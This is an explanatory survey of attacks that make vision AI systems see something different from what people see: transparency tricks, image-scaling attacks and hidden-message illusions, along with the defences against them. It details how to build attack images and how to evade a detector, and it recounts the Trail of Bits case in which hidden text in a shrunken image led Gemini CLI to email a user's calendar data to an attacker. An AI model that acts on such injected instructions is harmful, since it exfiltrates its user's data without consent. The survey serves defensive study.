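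Noever and McKee (2025), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*, also suggest flattening, though they note that it removes transparency that some people need, such as a designer who might want to place a logo on several backgrounds. A service that accepts only photographs could reject transparent files altogether without losing much. They also suggest switching quickly between backgrounds as people look at an image, so that any hidden picture becomes visible.

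Noever and McKee (2024) argued that developers would have to retrain or redesign their models to remove the weakness. This seems wrong, because a few lines of code can blend the image with a background before the model runs. Retraining a model to take alpha as a fourth input would not be enough, because what a person sees also depends on the background, which the model would need to know.

### How software handled transparency in 2026

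vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, shows that blending is practical but easy to leave incomplete. By 2026 it already blended files that had an alpha channel. However, a PNG can also record transparency in a separate list, called tRNS, which applies to particular colours instead of individual pixels. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026), a vulnerability notice from July, explains that vLLM's conversion discarded or changed this second kind of transparency, and compares the resulting attack to AlphaDog. It lists versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 as affected and rates the severity as medium, at 4.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, also lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected.

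The notice describes two related faults in vLLM. The library ignored the instruction in some photographs that tells image viewers to rotate them, so the model could receive a photograph upside down. It also loaded only the first frame of an animated image. In both cases, as with the dropped alpha channel, the software ignored part of the file that an image viewer uses.

Developers have since fixed the transparency flaw in vLLM, which now checks for both kinds of transparency. Its documentation page *Multimodal Inputs* says that vLLM replaces transparent areas with white by default. An operator whose users mostly view images on dark backgrounds would need to choose another colour.

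There is less evidence about commercial models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem, but this doesn't show how their current products behave. In *Understanding how gpt-image models on edits see "mask" and transparency*, a 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user made the back of a yellow car transparent and stored white in those pixels. OpenAI's image editor gpt-image-2 apparently treated the area as white, and the user concluded that the model had received no transparency data. But blending the image with a white background would give the same result. Repeating the test with a colour such as red stored in the transparent pixels would distinguish the two explanations.

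### Detecting attack files from their brightness

Xia and Chen propose a separate detector for operators who don't want to change a model's input code. It relies on the gap in brightness between the hidden and visible pictures, and compares their histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness:

1. Drop alpha to recover the stored picture.
2. Blend the file with each of the 256 possible shades of grey.
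3. Compare the histogram of each blended picture with that of the stored one.
4. Flag the file if any of the 256 comparisons shows an overlap below 5%.

The test set contained 1,000 ordinary PNG files from the web and 1,000 attack images that used those files as the visible pictures. 800 of the attack images targeted systems that drop the alpha channel, and 200 targeted systems that add a background. The detector classified all 2,000 files correctly, and the overlaps for the attack images were near zero.

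The result for ordinary files is hard to interpret because Xia and Chen don't report how many of those files used transparency. An opaque PNG looks the same on every background, so its overlap is always 100% and the detector can't flag it. Harmless files that do use transparency are a harder test. Suppose a scanned signature covers 3% of an image in black ink, and the software also stored black in the transparent pixels. The stored picture is completely black, but on a white background only 3% of the displayed pixels are black. The overlap is 3%, so the detector would flag the signature as an attack.

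The test also didn't include attackers who were trying to avoid detection. Xia and Chen argue that evasion is impossible, because any file with enough overlap to pass would reveal the hidden picture. However, the hidden picture only has to be darker than the visible one at each pixel, and a histogram ignores where the pixels are. Suppose the hidden picture brightens steadily from 0 on the left to 0.6 on the right, and the visible one from 0.3 to 0.9. Every hidden pixel is darker than the visible pixel in the same place, so nothing shows through on white. Both pictures contain the shades from 0.3 to 0.6, so their histograms overlap by 50%. By the compositing formula, the overlap stays above 30% on every other grey background.

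An attacker could draw two different subjects as modest changes in brightness over these gradients. The hidden picture would exceed the 0.2 limit and might show in viewers with a grey background, but it would stay hidden in a web browser with a white one. The perfect score therefore applies to files made by the standard recipe, and an operator who can flatten transparency doesn't need to rely on it.

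## Large images that change when they are shrunk

An opaque file can also hide a second picture if software shrinks it before passing it to the model. Suppose a service accepts a photograph of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels (16 million in total) and shrinks it to 224 by 224 (50,176) for its model. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, copies one pixel from the photograph for each position in the small picture and ignores the rest. An attacker can therefore control the model's entire input by changing only about 0.3% of the photograph's pixels.

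The pixels that the targeted system reads when it shrinks the image lie on a regular grid, about 18 apart in each direction. An attacker can replace them with the pixels of another picture and leave the other 99.7% unchanged. At full size, people see the original photograph with a faint scattering of dots. Their own software often shrinks the photograph to fit a window, but they still see the original if that software reads different pixels or averages neighbouring ones.

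### Filters that read several pixels

Other methods blend several pixels into each new one. Common versions of bilinear resizing use two pixels in each direction, and bicubic resizing uses four. In the example above, bilinear resizing uses at most 1.3% of the photograph's pixels and bicubic resizing at most 5%.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of nine pixels that bilinear resizing shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six old pixels have no effect. If the whole row has a brightness of 200 and an attacker changes those three pixels to 20, both new pixels are 20, although six of the nine original pixels are still at 200.

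The pixels in a blend often have unequal weights, which also helps the attacker, who can put most of the change into the pixels with the most weight. Suppose a new pixel takes 90% of its value from one old pixel and 10% from another, and the attacker wants to lower it by 82 levels. The change with the smallest L2 norm lowers the first pixel by 90 and the second by 10, which gives the required 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82.

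### Aliasing

Even without an attacker, shrinking can create patterns that aren't in the original. Suppose a photograph has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels and the software reads every 18th pixel. The samples fall 0, 8, 6, 4 and 2 pixels into the pattern, then at 0 again. The small picture therefore has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, equivalent to 90 pixels in the original, which has no stripes that far apart.

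To avoid this effect, called aliasing, software has to sample at least twice for each repeat of the finest pattern, or smooth out fine detail first. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker designs the fine detail so that the false pattern is a picture of their choice.

### A wolf in a picture of a sheep

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, developed an automatic way to make such images. They start with a large source image S for people and a small target image T for the model, and look for the change Δ that solves

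minimise ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ 255ε

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 255. With ε = 0.01, no value in the model's input may differ from the target by more than about 2.5 levels. The change to the large image has no fixed limit, but the search makes it as small as it can.

Making an image that changes when it is shrunk is much easier than attacking a neural network. Resizing only multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them up, so a search for the right pixel values can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In one example, a 672 by 224 pixel picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when shrunk to 224 by 224. The attack worked on the default resizing methods of the popular machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

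Xiao and colleagues also attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which don't reveal their input size or resizing method. Only 600 combinations were plausible (100 sizes and six methods), and the researchers tested four in each image, so they needed at most 150 queries to find the right one. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every picture, and Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

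Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began work on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

The test measured the services' answers but not whether people could see the sheep. The pictures were 800 by 600 pixels, only about three times the services' input size in each direction, so the attacker had few unused pixels for hiding the target image. Xiao and colleagues note that a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots. Cropping, rotating or filtering the image before resizing can also make the attack fail, unless the attacker knows about these steps and allows for them.

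Attackers could use these images for some of the same purposes as transparent files. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes getting restricted pictures past an automatic check. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) applies the technique to training data.

### The shrink ratio and the width of the filter

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to two numbers. The ratio β is the old width divided by the new one, and σ is the width of the filter, the number of old pixels that it covers in each direction. For a square image, the share of pixels that the software reads is at most

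(σ/β)²

If β is larger than σ, the filter skips some pixels. The attacker can increase β by submitting a larger image, and doubling its width and height cuts the share to a quarter. The developer controls σ through the choice of library and method. Quiring and colleagues found these filter widths in the source code of three libraries:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
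| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | – | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

If the width is fixed, resizing a large enough image skips some pixels, but if the width grows with β, every pixel affects the result. Area resizing averages all the pixels in each block, so it was safe from the standard attack in all three libraries. Pillow's other methods, except nearest-neighbour, also used every pixel.

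The researchers tested this on ImageNet photographs that were 2 to 10 times as large as the input of VGG19, an ordinary classifier. The attack nearly always controlled VGG19's answer, even with Pillow's wider filters. When 36 participants looked at the attack images, they missed most of those made for OpenCV and TensorFlow if the photograph was more than 5 times as large as the input. But with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden picture, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

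A developer can therefore be safe or exposed without knowing it. In Johann's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a security tester reports that his image classifier resisted the attack because he had switched from OpenCV to Pillow for unrelated reasons. OpenCV's default setting was vulnerable, but changing one argument in the resizing call fixed it. Pillow did not guarantee safety, since version 6.0 defaulted to nearest-neighbour resizing when a program called it directly.

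### Averaging blocks and repairing pixels

With area resizing, a single pixel in the original has almost no effect on the shrunken image. At a ratio of 18, each new pixel is the average of 324 old ones, so changing one of them from 200 to 0 lowers the average by only about 0.6. To lower the block's average from 200 to 50, an attacker would have to turn three-quarters of its pixels black.

Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks for area resizing. One spread small changes over each block, and the other turned as few pixels as possible fully black or white. Both controlled VGG19's prediction every time, but the researchers found parts of the hidden target image visible in every attack image, even when they chose source images that already resembled the target.

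Area resizing doesn't remove the altered pixels, however. Traces of a standard attack remain in the small picture, and the classifier may still mislabel it. Quiring and colleagues therefore developed a second defence, which repairs the image before an ordinary resizing method runs:

1. Work out which pixels the resizing method will read.
2. Take a window around each of these pixels, twice as wide and high as the shrink ratio.
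3. Leave out any other pixels in the window that the method will also read, since the attacker may have changed them too.
4. Replace the central pixel with the median, or middle value, of those that remain.

If an attacker puts a black pixel in a patch of sky with a brightness of about 200, the median is still about 200 and the black pixel disappears. This defence stopped every standard attack in the test. It restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attacked images and preserved it for at least 98.9% of unaltered ones. A faster version, which copies a random pixel from the window instead of computing the median, restored the answer for 88% to 98% of attacked images. Both took much less time than running VGG19.

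An attacker who knows that the defence uses a median must also change many of the surrounding pixels. The defence worked until the attacker could change about 40% of each window, and changing even 20% left clear traces.

### Why retraining the model does not help

These defences all act before the model runs. As with transparent files, adversarial training can't help, because the model receives a normal picture of a wolf and correctly labels it "wolf". *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack doesn't depend on the model or its learned features, because resizing can produce a perfect image of the attacker's chosen category.

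Adding attack images to the training set would make the model worse. Nearest-neighbour resizing may remove all of the sheep and leave only a wolf in the model's input, so labelling that input "sheep" would train the model to classify wolves as sheep.

A language model trained to ignore commands in pictures may not carry out a command written in the hidden picture, but it will still receive a different picture from the one the user sees.

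### A hidden command that sent out calendar data

In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described a prompt injection attack of this kind on current assistants. The security firm hid text in dark areas of a large image. Bicubic resizing turned the area behind the text red and left the letters black, so the model could read words that people couldn't see at full size.

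The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to the automation service Zapier. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and the assistant followed the hidden text and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The attack worked because Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken image and its settings file contained "trust=True", which approves every action through Zapier without asking the user. Trail of Bits says this setting was Zapier's default.

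The firm also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on five other systems:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a command-line tool called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

It gives no success rates, so the list shows that these systems were vulnerable but not how reliably the attack worked. The attacker first had to identify each system's resizing method, because an image designed for one method may fail on another.

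According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of press coverage, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because users have to override safety settings for the attack to succeed. Google's claim can be true even if Trail of Bits used Zapier's defaults, since Google's own defaults may be stricter. But someone who copies a recommended configuration may not realise that it turns off confirmation. Google's reply also addresses only the theft of data, and doesn't explain why the web interface should show users a different image from the one the model receives.

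### Later attacks on vision-language models

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, searched for effective hidden changes to an image, using a model's answers to adjust each new attempt. They report success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of the search, but their summary gives 84.5%. They also report more rounds of the search than calls to the model, although each round requires a call. Because of these inconsistencies, and because they tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 images, their results are weak evidence of how often the attack works.

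Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a different method in a larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. The team, which is not the one that developed M-Attack-V2, used an image generator to draw busy scenes, such as woven fabric or dense leaves, around the shapes of letters. An image counted as a success if a vision-language model's output didn't include the text when the image was 512 by 512 pixels but did after it was shrunk. They made 300 images and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

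| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack works well only when software shrinks an image so far that most photographs would lose nearly all their detail. Zhao and colleagues chose 64 by 64 pixels as a stress test and don't claim that commercial models use that size. They tested only models, so they also don't claim that people can't read the text at full size.

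They also put the images on web pages and had AI agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for baseline images, and GPT-4o noticed it in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%. Actions that served the attacker rose much less, from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. On 300 cases, that is only five or six more for each agent, which could be chance.

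More worryingly, defences barely reduced the attack's success in a separate test on a small open model, from 68% of images with no defence to 67% with either area resizing or a median filter. JPEG compression, blurring and random masking didn't help either. This is probably because the letters consist of broad patches of light and dark, which averaging preserves, whereas it would dilute scattered pixels. Quiring and colleagues' defences fix gaps in resizing that this attack doesn't rely on.

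Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text that a model finds in the 512-pixel image with the text it finds in nine smaller versions. It rejects the image if words appear consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images. After the attacker adapted to the defence, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on another 40 images.

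ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, but with so few images the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

### Size limits, previews and confirmation

Quiring and colleagues recommend area resizing where averaging doesn't harm later analysis. Trail of Bits advises services to limit upload sizes and avoid shrinking images at all, rather than look for the least vulnerable method. The 2026 results support this advice for hidden text, but area resizing is still an easy way to protect against the older attack.

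A size limit helps even if some shrinking remains. For a 224-pixel input, nearest-neighbour resizing reads only 0.3% of the pixels in an image 4,000 pixels a side. Lowering the maximum upload to 448 pixels a side raises that share to 25%, so an attacker would have to change a quarter of the picture. However, users lose detail they may need, such as small print in a scanned document, and many services can't expect people to upload pictures of exactly the right size.

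If a system does shrink or otherwise alter an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, which made the attack harder to notice. A preview of the altered image would reveal a wolf or a hidden command, whatever resizing method the system used. But it helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that collects images from web pages may process hundreds that its user never opens.

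According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defence for assistants that can take actions is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In the calendar demonstration, the user would have seen a request to email private data to an unfamiliar address and could have refused. Confirmation works however the attacker hid the command, but it doesn't help a moderation service that has already approved the wrong picture.

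## Hidden pictures that people can see and models miss

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known AI-generated picture of smartly dressed people on a city street at night. From a distance, their clothes spell "OBEY". A model that describes only the street has missed a word that people can read. People and the model receive the same picture here, whereas transparent files and large images that change when shrunk give the model a different picture from the one people see.

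### Coarse shapes and fine detail

The effect is older than image generators. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined two photographs so that people see a tiger close up and a cheetah from a few metres away. They treated each photograph as a sum of light and dark patterns, from broad ones that repeat a few times across the picture to fine ones that repeat many times. The hybrid image H is

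H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

where I₁ and I₂ give the strength of each pattern in the two photographs. The filter G₁ keeps the broad patterns of the first photograph, and 1 − G₂ keeps the fine patterns of the second. One hybrid had cut-offs of 16 and 48 repeats across the picture. If the two filters overlap too much, people see an ambiguous mixture close up.

Stepping back makes the fine patterns too small to see. From half a metre away, a print 20 centimetres wide fills about 23 degrees of a person's view, so a pattern that repeats 48 times across it has about two repeats per degree. From five metres, the print fills only 2.3 degrees, and the same pattern has about 21 repeats per degree. Squinting has a similar effect because it blurs fine detail. Shrinking the picture also removes fine detail. Each repeat needs at least two pixels, so a picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16.

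People usually see only one of the two pictures at a time. In earlier experiments by Schyns and Oliva, viewers named the coarse picture after 30 milliseconds and the fine one after 150, without realising there were two. The hidden picture is easier to overlook if its outlines match something in the visible one. In one hybrid, the top of a blurred elephant lies along the horizon, so its edge looks like part of the landscape.

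Models can recognise the coarse half of a simple hybrid. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) reports that model predictions on 63,000 fruit hybrids broadly matched human perception. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues asked people and models to choose one of 16 labels for each of 1,680 hybrids. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the coarse one 79.5% of the time, compared with 42% to 60% for four open vision-language models. Asking the models for the coarse object raised their rates only to 57% to 68%.

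### Scenes made by image generators

Image generators can now build both pictures into one scene. *Factorized Diffusion* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2024), for example, uses separate written descriptions for the coarse and fine parts of an image. Other generators follow a template, arranging trees, clothes or shadows so that they form a letter or symbol. The hidden shape may be harder for a model to find than in a simple hybrid, because every part of it is also a plausible part of the scene.

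Many of these pictures are harmless art, but people have also used them to spread hate. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) found AI-generated images on the forum 4chan that hid Nazi symbols, an antisemitic caricature and racist slogans.

Someone who posts such a picture wants people to notice the message and an automatic moderator to miss it. Like the spammer in Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained case, they can choose any scene that delivers the message. They don't need a gradient or any queries to the moderator, and can just keep the pictures that people can read. A norm bound doesn't apply, because there is no original image to measure a perturbation from. The model may describe the street correctly, but it errs by leaving out content that is in plain view. The picture is still an adversarial example under Goodfellow's definition if someone designed it to cause that error.

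### A test with 1,571 hateful illusions

Qu and colleagues combined 62 hateful messages with 30 descriptions of harmless scenes to make 1,860 images. The messages were 23 slurs or phrases and 39 pictures of hate symbols. Three members of the team then labelled every image in two rounds, with the majority deciding:

1. They looked at the original image. If they could see the complete message at once, they marked it as highly visible.
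2. They looked at blurred and shrunken versions of the remaining images. If the message appeared, they marked it as having low visibility. Otherwise, they excluded the image.

This left 1,571 images, 1,031 with high visibility and 540 with low visibility. The labellers knew the list of possible messages, so ordinary viewers might notice fewer of the messages.

The team tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models, and asked the vision-language models direct yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often some of these systems flagged the messages as hateful or unsafe, first on a plain background and then hidden in a scene.

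| Model | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's Omni moderation model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

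Q16 scored highest of the six classifiers. Among the vision-language models, LLaVA-Next did best, with 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols, when given step-by-step instructions to look for a hidden pattern.

GPT-4o flagged every plain message and almost none of the hidden ones, which is the clearest evidence that hiding the message matters. The SafeSearch and Omni results are weaker evidence because both also missed most of the plain messages. Even Q16's score overstates its ability to find hidden hate, because it also flagged 17% of harmless illusions that contained only a digit. Some of its correct answers may therefore have had nothing to do with the message.

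The models also missed hidden content that wasn't hateful. When Qu and colleagues asked the vision-language models to name what was hidden, each identified fewer than 10% of the digits.

### What the image encoder records

Many of the open models in this test use CLIP's image encoder, so Qu and colleagues examined its embeddings. Pictures of the same scene had similar embeddings whatever message they contained, and the embeddings matched the scene's description better than the message. Maps of the encoder's attention highlighted the right areas for words such as "truck" and "red bricks", but not for the hidden symbol.

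Qu and colleagues suggest that this comes from CLIP's training. Captions usually describe the most obvious things in a picture, and few of the pictures CLIP learned from were illusions of this kind. They didn't test these explanations separately.

At least one newer encoder does retain some information about the hidden content, though the presence of text is much clearer in its internal activity than what the text says. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, trained simple classifiers on the activity of the image encoder in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting hidden text, but only 0.72 at identifying individual Chinese characters and 0.61 at identifying Latin letters.

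### Does shrinking the picture help?

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested whether shrinking a picture helps a model find a hidden word, as stepping back can help a person. The test used HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated images with hidden words or objects. At full size, eleven vision-language models recognised at most 5.4% of the words or objects, and telling them to zoom out or adjust the contrast hardly helped. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised recognition to between 91% and 100%.

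Peng and colleagues tested newer models on the 56 HC-Bench images that contain text and got much lower scores than Li and colleagues. With the images shrunk to an eighth of their width and height, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.9% and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. Two people who were allowed to squint averaged only 35.7%. Li and colleagues' procedure may partly explain the difference, because it allows a follow-up question that names the hidden content, and a model can answer that question correctly by agreeing.

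Peng and colleagues also collected 1,076 pictures from a working moderation system, mostly profile photographs with web addresses, contact details or slogans hidden in them. The table shows how closely each model's transcription matched the correct text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Reader | Original picture | Shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 68.6 |
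| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |

These pictures came from real moderation failures, so they are probably harder for models than a random sample of hidden text. Nearly all mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, which also affects how the models rank. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Qwen3.5-9B on the letters but worse on the characters. People still read almost all of the text. Shrinking the pictures helped some models and hurt others.

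GPT-6 Astra scored zero on 947 of the original pictures. In 561 of these cases, it responded that it couldn't read the text or view the image. A moderation system could send pictures that get this response to a person to check, although its designers would need to measure how often the model responds this way to harmless pictures.

### Choosing among seven views

In July 2026, Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, proposed a detector that looks at several versions of each picture, because different filters reveal different messages. It uses seven views:

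- the original
- a slightly blurred version with stronger contrast
- a version that shows edges and joins small gaps between them
- a black-and-white mask that separates the likely foreground from the background
- the same mask with black and white reversed
- the foreground in its original colours on a plain background
- a heavily blurred version that keeps only broad shapes

The detector makes the same seven views of every template in a library of known messages. CLIP's encoder turns each view into an embedding, and small trained networks adjust the embeddings for comparison. Another network, called the gate, examines the picture's seven embeddings and gives each view a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The score for template j is

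Sⱼ = τ · Σₖ αₖ · sim(zₖ, tₖⱼ)

where αₖ is the weight of view k, zₖ and tₖⱼ are the adjusted embeddings of that view of the picture and the template, and τ is a scaling constant.

Suppose the original view has a similarity of 0.8 to a harmless digit and 0.3 to a hate symbol, while the blurred view's similarities are 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the digit scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. If the gate gives the blurred view a weight of 0.8 and the original 0.2, the symbol scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.48. The gate mostly favoured the blurred view for slurs. For clearly visible symbols, it gave more weight to the views that separate foreground from background.

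A separate part of the detector uses the weighted embeddings to classify the picture as harmful or harmless. Chen and Soydaner trained the system on some of Qu and colleagues' messages and tested it on others, together with harmless pictures of hidden digits. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful pictures flagged and the share of harmless ones passed. A detector that flagged everything would score 50%.

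| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fixed filter, without training | About 60% at most |
| Trained detector, original view only | 79.5% |
| Trained detector, seven views with equal weights | 89.1% |
| Trained detector, seven views with learned weights | 93.2% |

The 93.2% is not directly comparable with Q16's 20.9% to 24.5%, because Q16's figures count only hateful pictures. If false alarms were included, Q16's balanced accuracy would be roughly 52% to 54%. Training on illusions accounts for much of the improvement over that, and the extra views add about ten points. It is less certain that learned weights help, because the full detector's score varied by about three points across three training runs.

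Qu and colleagues had also retrained a whole CLIP model on hateful and harmless illusions, and it classified 93.8% of test images correctly. They don't say that they kept the test messages out of training, so Chen and Soydaner's test was probably harder.

Neither study tested current commercial models on hateful illusions. Chen and Soydaner repeat the results of Qu and colleagues, who tested no commercial models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2. Peng and colleagues tested more recent models, but only on reading hidden text, and didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

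### The cost of extra views

Using seven views means running the encoder seven times for each picture instead of once. The operator can compute the templates' embeddings in advance, but has to process every new upload. CLIP's encoder is small, so the extra computation may be manageable. Running a large vision-language model on seven versions of every upload would take much more computation.

Peng and colleagues avoided extra views by retraining Qwen3.5-9B. During training, a fixed copy of the model received the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct text. The model being trained received only the original and learned to match the copy's probabilities for each next piece of text. Its score on the moderation pictures rose from 26.5 to 88.6, while its score on one test of reading ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0. The smaller Ministral 3 3B scored only 12.5 with this method,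 compared with 48.1 after ordinary training on the correct answers.

A library of known messages also needs maintenance. Chen and Soydaner say operators can add new templates without retraining the system. But the part that decides whether a picture is harmful doesn't use the matched template, so a new template may help the detector identify a new symbol without making it flag the picture. They also report worse results on unfamiliar families of symbols.

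### False alarms

Extra views give a detector more chances to see something that isn't there. If each of seven views wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pictures, and the errors were independent, flagging a picture whenever any view did so would give a false-alarm rate of

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

Chen and Soydaner's hate detector makes one decision from all seven views, which avoids this problem. But they used an any-view rule on HC-Bench, where a small vision-language model's score rose from 17.0% on the original images to 98.2%. Every HC-Bench image contains hidden content, so that test can't measure the rule's false-alarm rate.

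In Qu and colleagues' test, blurring hateful illusions and increasing their contrast raised the share that GPT-4o flagged from 3% to 70%. That figure doesn't include harmless pictures, and the fixed filters in Chen and Soydaner's comparison did poorly when harmless pictures were counted too.

The full detector caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures but wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. All the harmless pictures contained hidden digits, which makes them unusually difficult, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs is unknown. Even a much lower rate could overwhelm reviewers. If a platform received a million pictures and 100 of them hid a hateful message, a detector that caught 96 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would send reviewers about 10,100 pictures, of which fewer than 1% would be hateful.

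Reviewers can also be wrong about what they see, because people tend to find faces in clouds and letters in branches (pareidolia). Cauberghs asks how moderators can tell these accidental resemblances from deliberate messages. Chen and Soydaner's detector can show a reviewer the matched template and the most heavily weighted view, which makes its decision easier to check. But a close match doesn't prove that anyone put the symbol there on purpose.
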